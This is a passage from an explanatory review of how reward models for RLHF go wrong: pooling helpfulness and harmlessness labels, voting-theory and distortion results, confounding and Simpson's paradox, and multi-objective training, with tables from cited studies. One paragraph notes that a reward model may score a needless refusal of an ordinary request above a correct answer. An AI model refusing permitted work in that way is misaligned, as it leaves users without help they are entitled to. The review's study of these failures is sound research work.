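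The team then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open language model, into separate reward models trained on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels and the mixture of the two. They tested these on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce content it should refuse. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. They also measured how often each model picked the answer that HH-RLHF annotators had chosen as more helpful.

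| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

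The standard model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response in 47 of the 187 pairs (25%). Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on two competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. The result fits their theory but doesn't isolate the effect it describes, because they didn't test a model that scores the two objectives separately and adds the scores. Such a model might also prefer some of the harmful responses. The relabelling also hid the objective more thoroughly than the original data did, so 25% isn't an estimate of the rate for reward models trained on ordinary HH-RLHF.

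The last four rows of the table come from their remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response. One version outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the categorical version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. Training maximises the probability that a score drawn from the preferred response's distribution exceeds one drawn from the rejected response's. The distribution can then be wide for responses that do well on one objective and badly on another.

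Ranking each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution reduced the number of harmful preferences. This cautious score penalises responses on which the objectives disagree. For the categorical version, it cut harmful preferences from 60 to 25, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed two points below the standard model's. Estimating the spread didn't help by itself. When responses were ranked by their mean scores, harmful ones won slightly more often than under the standard model.

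Developers can also use the spread to detect context that nobody recorded. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels and 77% with harmlessness labels, but only 53% with a mixture of the two. The earlier impossibility result still applies to this method. Different sets of qualities can produce identical labels, so the estimated distributions depend partly on the shape that developers assume.

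### Does one annotator per comparison solve the problem?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF works so well, even though its reward models can pass over the majority's choice, because developers usually collect only one label per comparison. Each pair then has a recorded win rate of either 0% or 100%, so a response's Borda count depends only on how many others it beats. They prove that, if exactly one annotator labels each pair, a response that beats all the others gets the highest reward. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

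The theorem is correct, but the majority on each pair is just the judgement of the one annotator who labels it. Suppose that annotator is chosen at random for each pair in the three-response example. A then wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and B wins both with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same reward. So A comes first less often than B, although most annotators prefer A to either alternative.

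Reward models also learn from many prompts at once. Suppose 1,000 prompts each offer a choice between a warmer answer and a more accurate one, with one label per prompt. If 60% of the labels are based on tone and the rest on accuracy, about 600 will favour the warmer answer and 400 the more accurate one. To the extent that the reward model treats these prompts alike, it is again fitting a 60% win rate for the warmer answer.

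Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labelling. For datasets with several annotators per response, such as HelpSteer2, they propose using one majority verdict per pair, as Ge and colleagues tried. With unrestricted rewards, this ranks responses by Copeland score, so A comes first in the three-response example. But it requires many more labels, and it worsens the result in the tone and accuracy example, where A's share of wins rises from 60% to 100% even though B is still better on average by 1.4 points.

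### Average quality

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this kind of loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average quality to the average quality of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half the achievable quality.

Their users are less predictable than those in the Borda theorem. Each user rates responses between 0 and 1 and chooses between them according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β sets how reliably the user chooses the response they rate higher. Inconsistent choices are useful because they show that a preference is weak. In the tone and accuracy example, suppose people who judge accuracy always choose B, but those who judge tone find the responses close and choose A less than five times in six. B then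 wins most comparisons overall. This information about the strength of preferences disappears as people act more consistently on slight preferences.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many users there are. If a user would choose a worst-rated response over a best-rated one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. For RLHF with no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting model, the worst case is above that figure and at most its square, about 5.5.

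In practice, developers limit how far the policy can move, and RLHF's worst case can then grow exponentially with β. A small version of the paper's construction has three responses, X, Y and Z. Suppose 96% of users rate Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 4% rate Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. X's average rating is 0.19 and Y's is 0.04. With β at 4.6, X beats Z in 4.4% of comparisons and Y beats Z in 4.9%, because the 4% almost always choose Y over Z but choose between X and Z at random. If almost all the comparisons involve Z, the best-fitting reward model gives Y a higher reward than X, although X would beat Y 69% of the time.

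This error does no harm if the policy can produce Z. But if the starting model almost never writes Z and the policy has to stay close to that model, the choice is in practice between X and Y. Training then favours Y, which has about a fifth of X's average quality.

These are worst cases, so they don't predict how much quality a typical reward model loses. The exponential result also relies on comparisons of responses that are very different from the starting model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses match the starting model's. They show that an alternative to RLHF, Nash learning from human feedback, never exceeds the 2.34 bound at this β. It uses win rates directly to look for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat head-to-head.

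Xiao and colleagues defend majority support and Gölz and colleagues measure average quality, so both sets of results can hold. Which standard matters more depends on where the judgements come from. When they come from different people, the majority has some claim to decide. However, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that differences between voting and RLHF affect how results about one apply to the other, and this clearly matters when the judgements concern different objectives. If 60% of judgements concern tone, that may only mean that developers collected more comparisons about tone. Collecting more about accuracy could reverse the ranking without anyone changing their mind. For objectives, average quality under openly chosen weights is the more sensible standard, and pooling comparisons can't guarantee that it is met.

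### Keeping the judgements apart

The obvious remedy is to fit separate rewards. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, using 971 comparisons on 20 prompts from 60 simulated raters. Twenty raters favoured concise answers, 20 detailed answers and 20 technical answers. A single pooled reward matched the raters' choices 46.9% of the time. When the team sorted the raters into three clusters and fitted a reward for each, accuracy rose to 67.9%, with improvements for every group.

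This is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The raters were programs with built-in preferences, and only a quarter of them were held back for testing. The pooled reward also did worse than guessing. Pooling alone shouldn't cause that, since a reward that followed the majority on each pair would be right at least half the time. The reward model was a simple logistic regression on fixed embeddings, and it probably fitted badly for other reasons too.

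Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used human ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person in the training data, then measured how satisfied overlapping groups would be with the coffees each method served. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 when Nash learning chose one mix of coffees for everybody, and 1.08 when the mix could depend on a person's groups. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the single learned mix was worse for that group than no learning. The study compares policies and doesn't fit a reward model, but it shows that pooling human judgements can leave some groups less satisfied.

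Judgements made on different grounds are much harder to separate when nobody recorded the grounds. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that you can't tell from win rates alone how many people favour each response. For example, if half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B, but A is the favourite of half the annotators in the first case and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues can still work out from the win rates a range of possible sizes for the group that favours each response, and they use that range to set how often the policy gives that response.

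Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for going further and learning each user's preferences, because a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. Gârbacea concedes that personal rewards could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their current values or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes fixed safety limits that apply to everyone. The argument is strongest for matters of taste, such as length and formality. It helps less with the tone and accuracy example, because the same user may want both, and a personal reward model trained on that user's unlabelled mixture of judgements would face the same problem.

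## Third explanation: confounding between objectives, prompts and features

Pooling can cause errors even when annotators, objectives and prompts are matched at random. In practice, people who care about different objectives often write different prompts, and so see different responses. The same factor can then influence both what appears in a comparison and how somebody labels it. Such a factor, called a confounder, makes two things occur together although neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the example of people who sleep in their clothes and wake up with headaches. Drinking the night before causes both, and the association disappears among people who drank the same amount.

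In preference data, the misleading association is often between quality and a surface feature, a property such as length, formatting or flattery that can accompany quality but is not itself quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several such features at once. These features correlate with one another, and each carries some information about quality, so a reward model that uses them will often rank responses correctly.

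### A hedged answer that is usually right

Suppose every comparison sets a careful language model against a careless one. The careful model hedges ("I'm not entirely sure, but…") and is usually right, while the careless model answers directly and is often wrong. Annotators check the facts and strongly prefer correct answers, but find hedging mildly annoying. Being the only correct response multiplies a response's odds of winning by 6, and hedging multiplies them by 2/3.

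| Which response is correct | Odds that the hedged response wins | Its win rate | Share of comparisons | Share if hedging and correctness are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hedged one | 6 × 2/3 = 4 | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Both or neither | 2/3 | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Only the direct one | 1/6 × 2/3 = 1/9 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Overall win rate of the hedged response | | | 65% | 42% |

With shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the hedged response wins 65% of the time. If the reward model's embedding contains information about hedging but none about correctness, the loss is lowest when hedging gets a reward of log(0.65/0.35), or +0.62. With correctness held fixed, the true effect of hedging is log(2/3), or −0.41. The learned reward is higher because it also includes the benefit of being correct.

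When two answers are equally correct, this reward model scores the hedged one higher, although annotators would choose it only 40% of the time. It also scores a hedged wrong answer above a direct correct one, although annotators would prefer the direct correct answer 90% of the time. If the objectives are correctness and directness, the hedged wrong answer is worse on both.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Adding the missing information reduces it, but collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't, because the reward already matches the 65% win rate exactly. If the embedding fully captured correctness, the best fit would give correctness a weight of log 6, or +1.79, and hedging a weight of −0.41, and both errors would disappear. Partial information may not be enough. If the reward model could detect differences in correctness in a random half of the comparisons, and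 treated the responses as equally correct in the rest, the best weight for hedging would still be +0.31.

The labels don't reveal the mistake either. Annotators who ignored correctness and liked hedging could also choose the hedged response 65% of the time. Without a record of correctness, nobody could tell the two groups apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that when a common cause is unmeasured, the observed data are compatible with any causal effect.

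The reward for hedging can have the wrong sign even when hedging and correctness are less strongly associated than in this example. If only the direct response is correct in 10% of comparisons, the sign is wrong when only the hedged response is correct in more than 32.5% of them.

If hedging and correctness are unrelated, as in the last column of the table, the hedged response wins 42% of comparisons and hedging gets a reward of −0.32. The sign is now right, but the effect is smaller than the true −0.41. This shrinkage occurs even without confounding, because the log-odds of an average win rate generally differ from the average of the log-odds. Kenah (2023) explains in *Rothman diagrams* that pooling of this kind moves an odds ratio towards no effect but never past it, whereas confounding can reverse the sign. The Bradley–Terry loss works in log-odds, so even a perfectly balanced dataset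 can produce rewards that are somewhat too small. This matters less than a reversed sign, because an omitted factor unrelated to the other features tends to shrink all their weights by roughly the same proportion.

### How real reward models treat hedging

Real reward models tend to make the opposite mistake. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers that were otherwise identical. When both answers were wrong, all five preferred the one without the hedge. When only the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Only the hedge changed, so it must have lowered the reward.

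That test doesn't explain how the reward models came to penalise hedging. They may be reproducing annotators' preferences. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average rewards of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. It also found a bias against hedges in human preference data.

Confounding could make the penalty for hedging larger than annotators' dislike of it justifies. If language models hedge mainly when they are wrong, the shares in the example might be 10%, 20% and 70%. The hedged response would then win 23% of comparisons, and a reward model without information about correctness would estimate the effect of hedging as −1.21, about three times its true effect. To separate dislike of hedging from dislike of wrong answers, researchers would need to know which responses in the training comparisons were correct.

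### Simpson's paradox and its limit

In the hedging example, hedging lowers a response's chances of being preferred at every level of correctness but appears to raise them in the pooled data. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses in every subgroup.

Kenah describes a study of 1,314 women in Newcastle upon Tyne. Over 20 years, 23.9% of the smokers and 31.4% of the nonsmokers died, so smoking seemed to protect them. But among women under 65, 18.2% of the smokers died, compared with 12.1% of the nonsmokers, and among older women the rates were almost equal, at 85.7% and 85.5%. The smokers were younger on average, which hid the harm. Applying the age mix of the whole study to both groups gives death rates of 30.6% for smokers and 25.6% for nonsmokers.

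Pooling different types of prompt can't reverse a preference between two options if annotators compare them directly and the same option wins more often on every type. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 55% of the time on easy prompts and 70% of the time on hard ones. A's pooled win rate is a weighted average of those figures, so it must lie between 55% and 70%, whatever the mix of prompts. This is an instance of a general theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, which rules out a reversal when the grouping factor is uncorrelated with the treatment. Prompt type is uncorrelated with chatbot here because every comparison includes both chatbots, so they face the same mix of prompts. The hedging example doesn't contradict this, because hedged responses won 80% of comparisons in one group and 10% in another, so there was no consistent preference to reverse.

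The guarantee covers only the direct win rate between A and B. The fitted rewards for A and B also depend on comparisons with other responses, and those comparisons can put two responses in the wrong order, as Gölz and colleagues' example showed.

Ratings of single responses don't have even this limited protection, because two chatbots may answer different mixes of prompts.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average rating |
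|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 8 on each of 10 | 4 on each of 90 | 4.4 |
| Chatbot B | 7 on each of 90 | 3 on each of 10 | 6.6 |

A scores one point higher than B on both easy and hard prompts, but B has the higher average because it answered mostly easy ones. If each chatbot's prompts were half easy and half hard, A would average 6 and B would average 5.

Datasets such as HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback avoid most of this problem by collecting ratings of several responses to the same prompt. A reward model also receives the prompt, so it may learn that ratings are lower on hard questions. The risk is greater when people choose which chatbot to ask each question and rate only the answer they get, especially if a question's difficulty isn't clear from its text.

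### When separating the groups is a mistake

When Simpson's paradox arises, whether analysts should compare responses within groups depends on what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of birth control pills, which can cause blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. Comparing only women with the same pregnancy status would leave out the pill's effect on clots through preventing pregnancy. Pregnancy is a mediator, a step between cause and effect, and analysts can't distinguish a mediator from a confounder from the statistics alone.

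Length raises the same difficulty. A response may be long because a verbose model wrote it, or because it includes a worked example that helps the reader. In the second case, a correction that removes everything associated with length also removes some of the example's value. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides an embedding into causal factors, which determine the true reward, and non-causal ones, such as length and style. This states the goal clearly, but developers still have to decide which features belong in which group.

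*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows what happens when that decision is wrong. It studies language models that act as judges, which have the same statistical problem. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, length correlated with the human score at 0.79. Correcting the judge for length reduced its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The correction did help on a benchmark where length was unrelated to quality.

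### What the data must satisfy

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) set out conditions under which comparisons reveal what causes people's preferences. They model the prompt and two responses as a medical treatment and the label as its outcome. Each annotator has a potential label for every comparison they might have seen, but the data contain labels only for the comparisons they saw, and the aim is to predict the rest.

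They begin with three assumptions:

- **Consistency.** The recorded label is the annotator's potential label for the comparison they actually saw.
- **Unconfoundedness.** Annotators' potential labels are statistically independent of which comparisons they receive.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the win rate among people who saw a pair equals what it would be if everybody had seen it. The log-odds of that win rate then give the true difference in reward.

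No dataset comes close to covering every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace positivity with two assumptions about features:

- **Latent sufficiency.** Some set of features, such as correctness, tone and topic, captures everything about the text that affects the reward.
- **Latent positivity.** Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

If annotators have different objectives, and those objectives affect which comparisons they see, two of the assumptions must hold separately for each objective. Among people judging harmlessness, for example, labels must be independent of which comparisons those people see, and every combination of features must be possible. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward model can still be right when one of them fails, but this is no longer guaranteed.

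### Does ordinary data collection meet these assumptions?

Consistency is the easiest to meet, since it mostly requires accurate records of people's choices. Unconfoundedness is harder, and it fails when people write their own prompts and then judge the answers, as when a chatbot shows its user two responses and asks which is better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like that level of detail. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward jargon on medical questions, although a patient asking the same question might need a simpler answer.

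HH-RLHF breaks the assumption by design, because the objective determined both the kind of prompt that workers wrote and the standard for labelling responses. HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback do better because every response has a rating on every objective, so the objective can't depend on the prompt.

Some datasets combine both methods. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one, Community Alignment, for which 3,603 people in five countries first judged responses to prompts the researchers had written, then wrote their own. If reward models trained on the two parts ranked the same responses differently, that could be a sign of confounding, although the two kinds of prompt may also differ in other ways.

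Giving people prompts they didn't write doesn't remove every confounder. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators' working conditions could distort their labels, and that shared conditions could distort many people's labels in the same way. This would become confounding if, for example, a contractor always scheduled red-teaming work at the end of a long shift. The paper presents the problem as plausible and testable but doesn't measure it.

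The hedging example violates the assumption of latent sufficiency for the reward model, because annotators can judge correctness and the reward model can't. Developers can't test this assumption directly, since they don't have a complete list of what affects people's choices.

Latent positivity often barely holds, because good qualities tend to occur together. To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the truthfulness and instruction-following ratings in UltraFeedback. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and labelled comparisons with that formula. They built training sets of 15,000 comparisons that differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between the two responses correlated with the gap in instruction-following. The reward models received the texts and labels but not the ratings.

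| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar comparisons | Accuracy when the two objectives conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The last column covers comparisons in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. These conflicts are harder even for the reward model trained without any correlation, so the best measure of the harm from correlation is the fall within that column, from 64.5% to 57.8%. A reward model can learn how to trade one objective for the other only from conflicts, and, as in HelpSteer2, a high correlation makes them rare. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, conflicts make up half of all comparisons at a correlation of zero but only 14% at 0.9. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

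More data should eventually solve this problem, unlike missing information about correctness, because a large enough dataset would contain plenty of the conflicts. But developers might not learn from an ordinary test that they need more data, since accuracy on similar comparisons fell by less than two points. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) had already found that high accuracy on new comparisons can be misleading. Policies trained on the learned rewards did poorly by the true reward, yet the learned rewards scored them above policies trained on the true reward.

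### When the prompt gives away the objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main case study concerns confounding by objective. They used Siththaranjan and colleagues' extended version of HH-RLHF, in which GPT-3.5 had labelled some comparisons on the opposite objective. This allowed them to vary how closely the annotator's objective matches the type of prompt. They call this parameter ρ:

ρ = P(prompt type matches the annotator's objective).

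At ρ = 1, as in the original dataset, people judging helpfulness see only prompts from the helpful half, and people judging harmlessness see only prompts from the harmless half. At ρ = 0.5, prompt type is unrelated to the objective, so there is no confounding.

They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with values of ρ from 0.5 to 1 and equal numbers of labels for each objective. They trained three kinds of reward model on fixed embeddings from Llama 3 8B, a small open language model. All three received each label's objective, but not which half of the dataset the prompt came from.

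- **Base.** A single network receives the embedding and the objective, and outputs a reward.
- **Multihead.** A shared network first turns the embedding into a new representation. Two separate output networks then compute a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward from it.
- **Adversarial.** This adds a further network to the multihead model, which tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training rewards the shared network for predicting preferences well and for making that guess fail.

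The adversarial model is meant to discard information about the type of prompt. If the shared representation encodes that a prompt came from the red-teaming half, the output networks can rely on that instead of on the features that make the response helpful or harmful. The training data didn't label prompt types, so the objective is used as a substitute.

The table shows accuracy on new comparisons. A case is consistent if the objective matches the type of prompt, such as a harmlessness judgement on a red-teaming prompt, and inconsistent otherwise.

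| ρ | Base, inconsistent | Multihead, inconsistent | Adversarial, inconsistent | Base, consistent | Multihead, consistent | Adversarial, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
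| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

As ρ rises, every model gets worse on inconsistent cases and better on consistent ones. At ρ = 1, accuracy on inconsistent cases is between 53.5% and 54.9%, not much better than guessing. A developer who tested only on data collected the same way would see no inconsistent cases, and might conclude that the most confounded training set was the best.

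The adversarial model's advantage on inconsistent cases is largest at ρ = 0.8, where it beats the multihead model by 2.7 points and the base model by 4.6. At ρ = 0.9 it leads them by 2.6 and 3.0 points respectively, but at ρ = 1 the base model is slightly ahead. The method therefore helps when the confounding is strong but incomplete, and fails on HH-RLHF as Anthropic collected it (ρ = 1). At ρ = 0.8, the harmlessness output can learn about ordinary requests for help from about 6,000 inconsistent comparisons in the training set, but at ρ = 1 there are none, and changing the network can't make up for the missing data.

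Hiding the type of prompt could also remove information relevant to the reward. Whether a response is harmful often depends on what the user asked for, so some of the information that identifies a red-teaming prompt also helps in judging the response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the prompt can change which response is better, since the ideal length of a summary differs from that of a short story. In their results, hiding this information does more harm than good only at ρ = 1, but a stronger penalty or different data might make it harmful in other cases.

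The size of the confounding effect is uncertain, because GPT-3.5 labelled the inconsistent cases, and its labels often differed from the human annotators' even on the same objective. Some of the difference between consistent and inconsistent cases could come from this change in labelling. At ρ = 0.5, where there is no confounding, the adversarial model already does 2.6 points worse on inconsistent cases. The fall within the inconsistent column, from 63.7% to 53.5%, is better evidence, because GPT-3.5 labelled all those test cases. But raising ρ also leaves fewer inconsistent comparisons to learn from, so confounding may not explain the whole fall.

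These reward models also had an advantage over most, because they were given the objective behind every label. An ordinary reward model trained on HH-RLHF has to infer the objective, and Siththaranjan and colleagues found that it can often do so from the prompt. It can then apply one standard to requests for help and another to attempts to cause harm, which avoids some of the pooling errors. But it may apply the wrong standard to a prompt that resembles the other type. For example, it might treat a question about how to kill a frozen computer process as red-teaming, and score a needless refusal higher than a correct answer. The case study doesn't measure how often this happens.

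### Asking people for their reasons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random assignment of prompts to a representative group of people as the gold standard. They also recommend collecting pairs of responses that differ in only one feature, and asking annotators to explain their choices. An explanation could reveal the annotator's objective and the feature that mattered. In the hedging example, if most annotators wrote "this one is correct", developers would have a reason not to attribute the preference to the hedge.

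*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) develops a method of this kind. It converts each written reason into an embedding and splits the reward into a part that aligns with the reason and a part that doesn't. Training encourages the aligned part to account for the person's choice. The method depends on the reasons being accurate. Someone who prefers a response because it sounds confident may sincerely write that it is more accurate, and that reason would hide the confounding it was meant to expose.

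## The contrary view: labels on several objectives mostly make reward models better

Written reasons are one way to recover what a preference label leaves out. A more direct way is to have annotators judge each objective separately and to keep those judgements apart. On this view, labels on several objectives do harm only when developers combine them into a single judgement, so the remedy is to collect more information about objectives.

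This would help with several of the errors described so far. In the example where 60% of judgements were about tone, separate ratings would record that response A is 1 point better on tone and B is 5 points better on accuracy. In the hedging example, ratings of correctness would train the reward model to detect correctness directly, so it would rely less on hedging as a substitute. Ratings also record how large a difference is. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

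### One output per objective

To use such ratings, developers attach several outputs to the embedding, one for each objective. If annotators rated a response y₁, …, yₖ on k objectives and the model predicts s₁, …, sₖ, the training loss for that response is

(s₁ − y₁)² + … + (sₖ − yₖ)².

A weighted sum then turns the predictions into one reward:

R = w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ.

NVIDIA trained its HelpSteer2 reward model this way, with five outputs. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a variant for judging research questions that has a small Transformer for each objective and predicts a category instead of a number.

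A fully flexible model trained with squared error ranks responses by average rating instead of Borda count. If three annotators rate a response 1, 4 and 4, the prediction with the lowest loss is their mean, 3. Each prediction depends only on that response's own ratings, so adding near-copies of a third response can't change the order of the first two.

Separate outputs also fix the error in the six-response example, where the Bradley–Terry fit put c′ below c although both voters preferred c′. If the data contain each voter's scores and the model fits one linear output to each voter, it recovers both voters' directions exactly. Each voter scores c′ 0.01 above c, so any weighted average of the two outputs with positive weights also scores c′ 0.01 above c.

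### Asking annotators separate questions

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they never had to weigh one against the other.

Workers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Agreement doesn't prove that labels are right, but these figures suggest that some of the noise in overall preferences comes from workers weighing the objectives differently.

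The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a separate cost model on the harmlessness labels. The cost model uses the Bradley–Terry loss plus terms that push the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that when both responses are harmless, the Bradley–Terry loss still pushes one of them towards a higher cost. The paper gives examples of safe responses that the cost model classified as unsafe.

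When Dai and colleagues trained a policy on the overall preferences instead, it became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also reports better policies from separate labels. But both comparisons changed the training method along with the labels, so the agreement rates are clearer evidence for asking separate questions.

### Training on ratings and comparisons together

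Careful ratings are expensive, and comparisons are much easier to collect in bulk. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed using both in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They hypothesized that a reward model trained only on comparisons cannot pick up fine differences in quality, and that ratings would force its embedding to represent them. Comparisons would make up for the shortage of ratings.

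Their model, SMORM, has one output for overall preference and several for the rated objectives, all computed from the same embedding. Training adjusts the embedding to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons plus the squared error on the ratings. The comparisons and ratings can cover different prompts and responses. After training, developers can use the preference output alone, the average of the rating outputs, or a mixture.

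The table shows scores on RewardBench. The runs with 400,000 comparisons used UltraFeedback's ratings, and the runs with 40,000 used HelpSteer2's.

| Base model and number of comparisons | Comparisons only | Ratings only | Joint training, preference output | Joint training, rating outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
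| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |

On the preference output, joint training on ratings and comparisons beat training on either one alone in every row. Ratings alone never beat comparisons alone, and with Gemma and UltraFeedback they did little better than guessing. So the results support adding ratings to comparisons, but not replacing comparisons with ratings.

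The benefit extended to prompts unlike the training data. When Gemma was trained on HelpSteer2's ratings and 400,000 comparisons from a collection called Unified-Feedback, its preference output scored 83.2 on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 73.4 for the model trained only on comparisons. On MT-Bench the improvement was smaller, from 71.2 to 73.4, and an ensemble of three ordinary reward models did slightly better, at 73.7.

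Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies and to select the best of up to 405 responses, again on unfamiliar prompts. They measured quality with a larger reward model, and its scores kept rising when the reward model being tested was jointly trained. With Gemma, averaging two separately trained models, one for preference and one for ratings, selected lower-scoring responses than the ordinary reward model did. But the larger model was also trained on comparisons, so its scores couldn't reveal an error it shared with the model being tested.

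Most of these tests gave the joint model extra responses as well as extra labels. A cleaner test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and took both the comparisons and the ratings from UltraFeedback. Adding the ratings raised the RewardBench score from 52.9 to 56.4. All the improvement came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 36.7% to 49.6%, and from a set of difficult chat questions. Accuracy on safety fell by about one point. Both models were weak, so this is modest support for the hypothesis.

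### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average rating score:

average rating score ≥ c × preference score − ε.

Here c and ε are constants that depend on the data and the embedding. The main assumption is that the ratings, summed over the objectives, don't tend to fall as the preference score rises. This is plausible when annotators choose responses that are better on most objectives. It is less plausible for HH-RLHF, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Even when the summed ratings tend to rise with the preference score, the ratings on one objective can fall.

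The bound also doesn't guarantee that the two scores rank responses alike. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, a response with a preference score of 4 must have an average rating score of at least 1, and one with a preference score of 2 must have at least 0. If their average rating scores are 1 and 3, the first response has the higher preference score but the lower rating score.

A second theorem states that joint training reduces prediction error, because each kind of label adds information about the shared embedding. The proof treats systematic error as approximately zero because the model is large enough and trained for long enough. Statistical artefacts are systematic errors, so the theorem shows that ratings reduce noise, but not that they remove artefacts.

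### Why ratings alone did poorly

Zhang and colleagues used RM-Bench, a test that separates content from style, to investigate the weakness of ratings alone. The better answer is detailed and the worse one concise in the easy pairs, the reverse is true in the hard pairs, and the styles match in the normal pairs. They trained a ratings-only model on HelpSteer2 and measured how its predictions differed between the better and worse answers.

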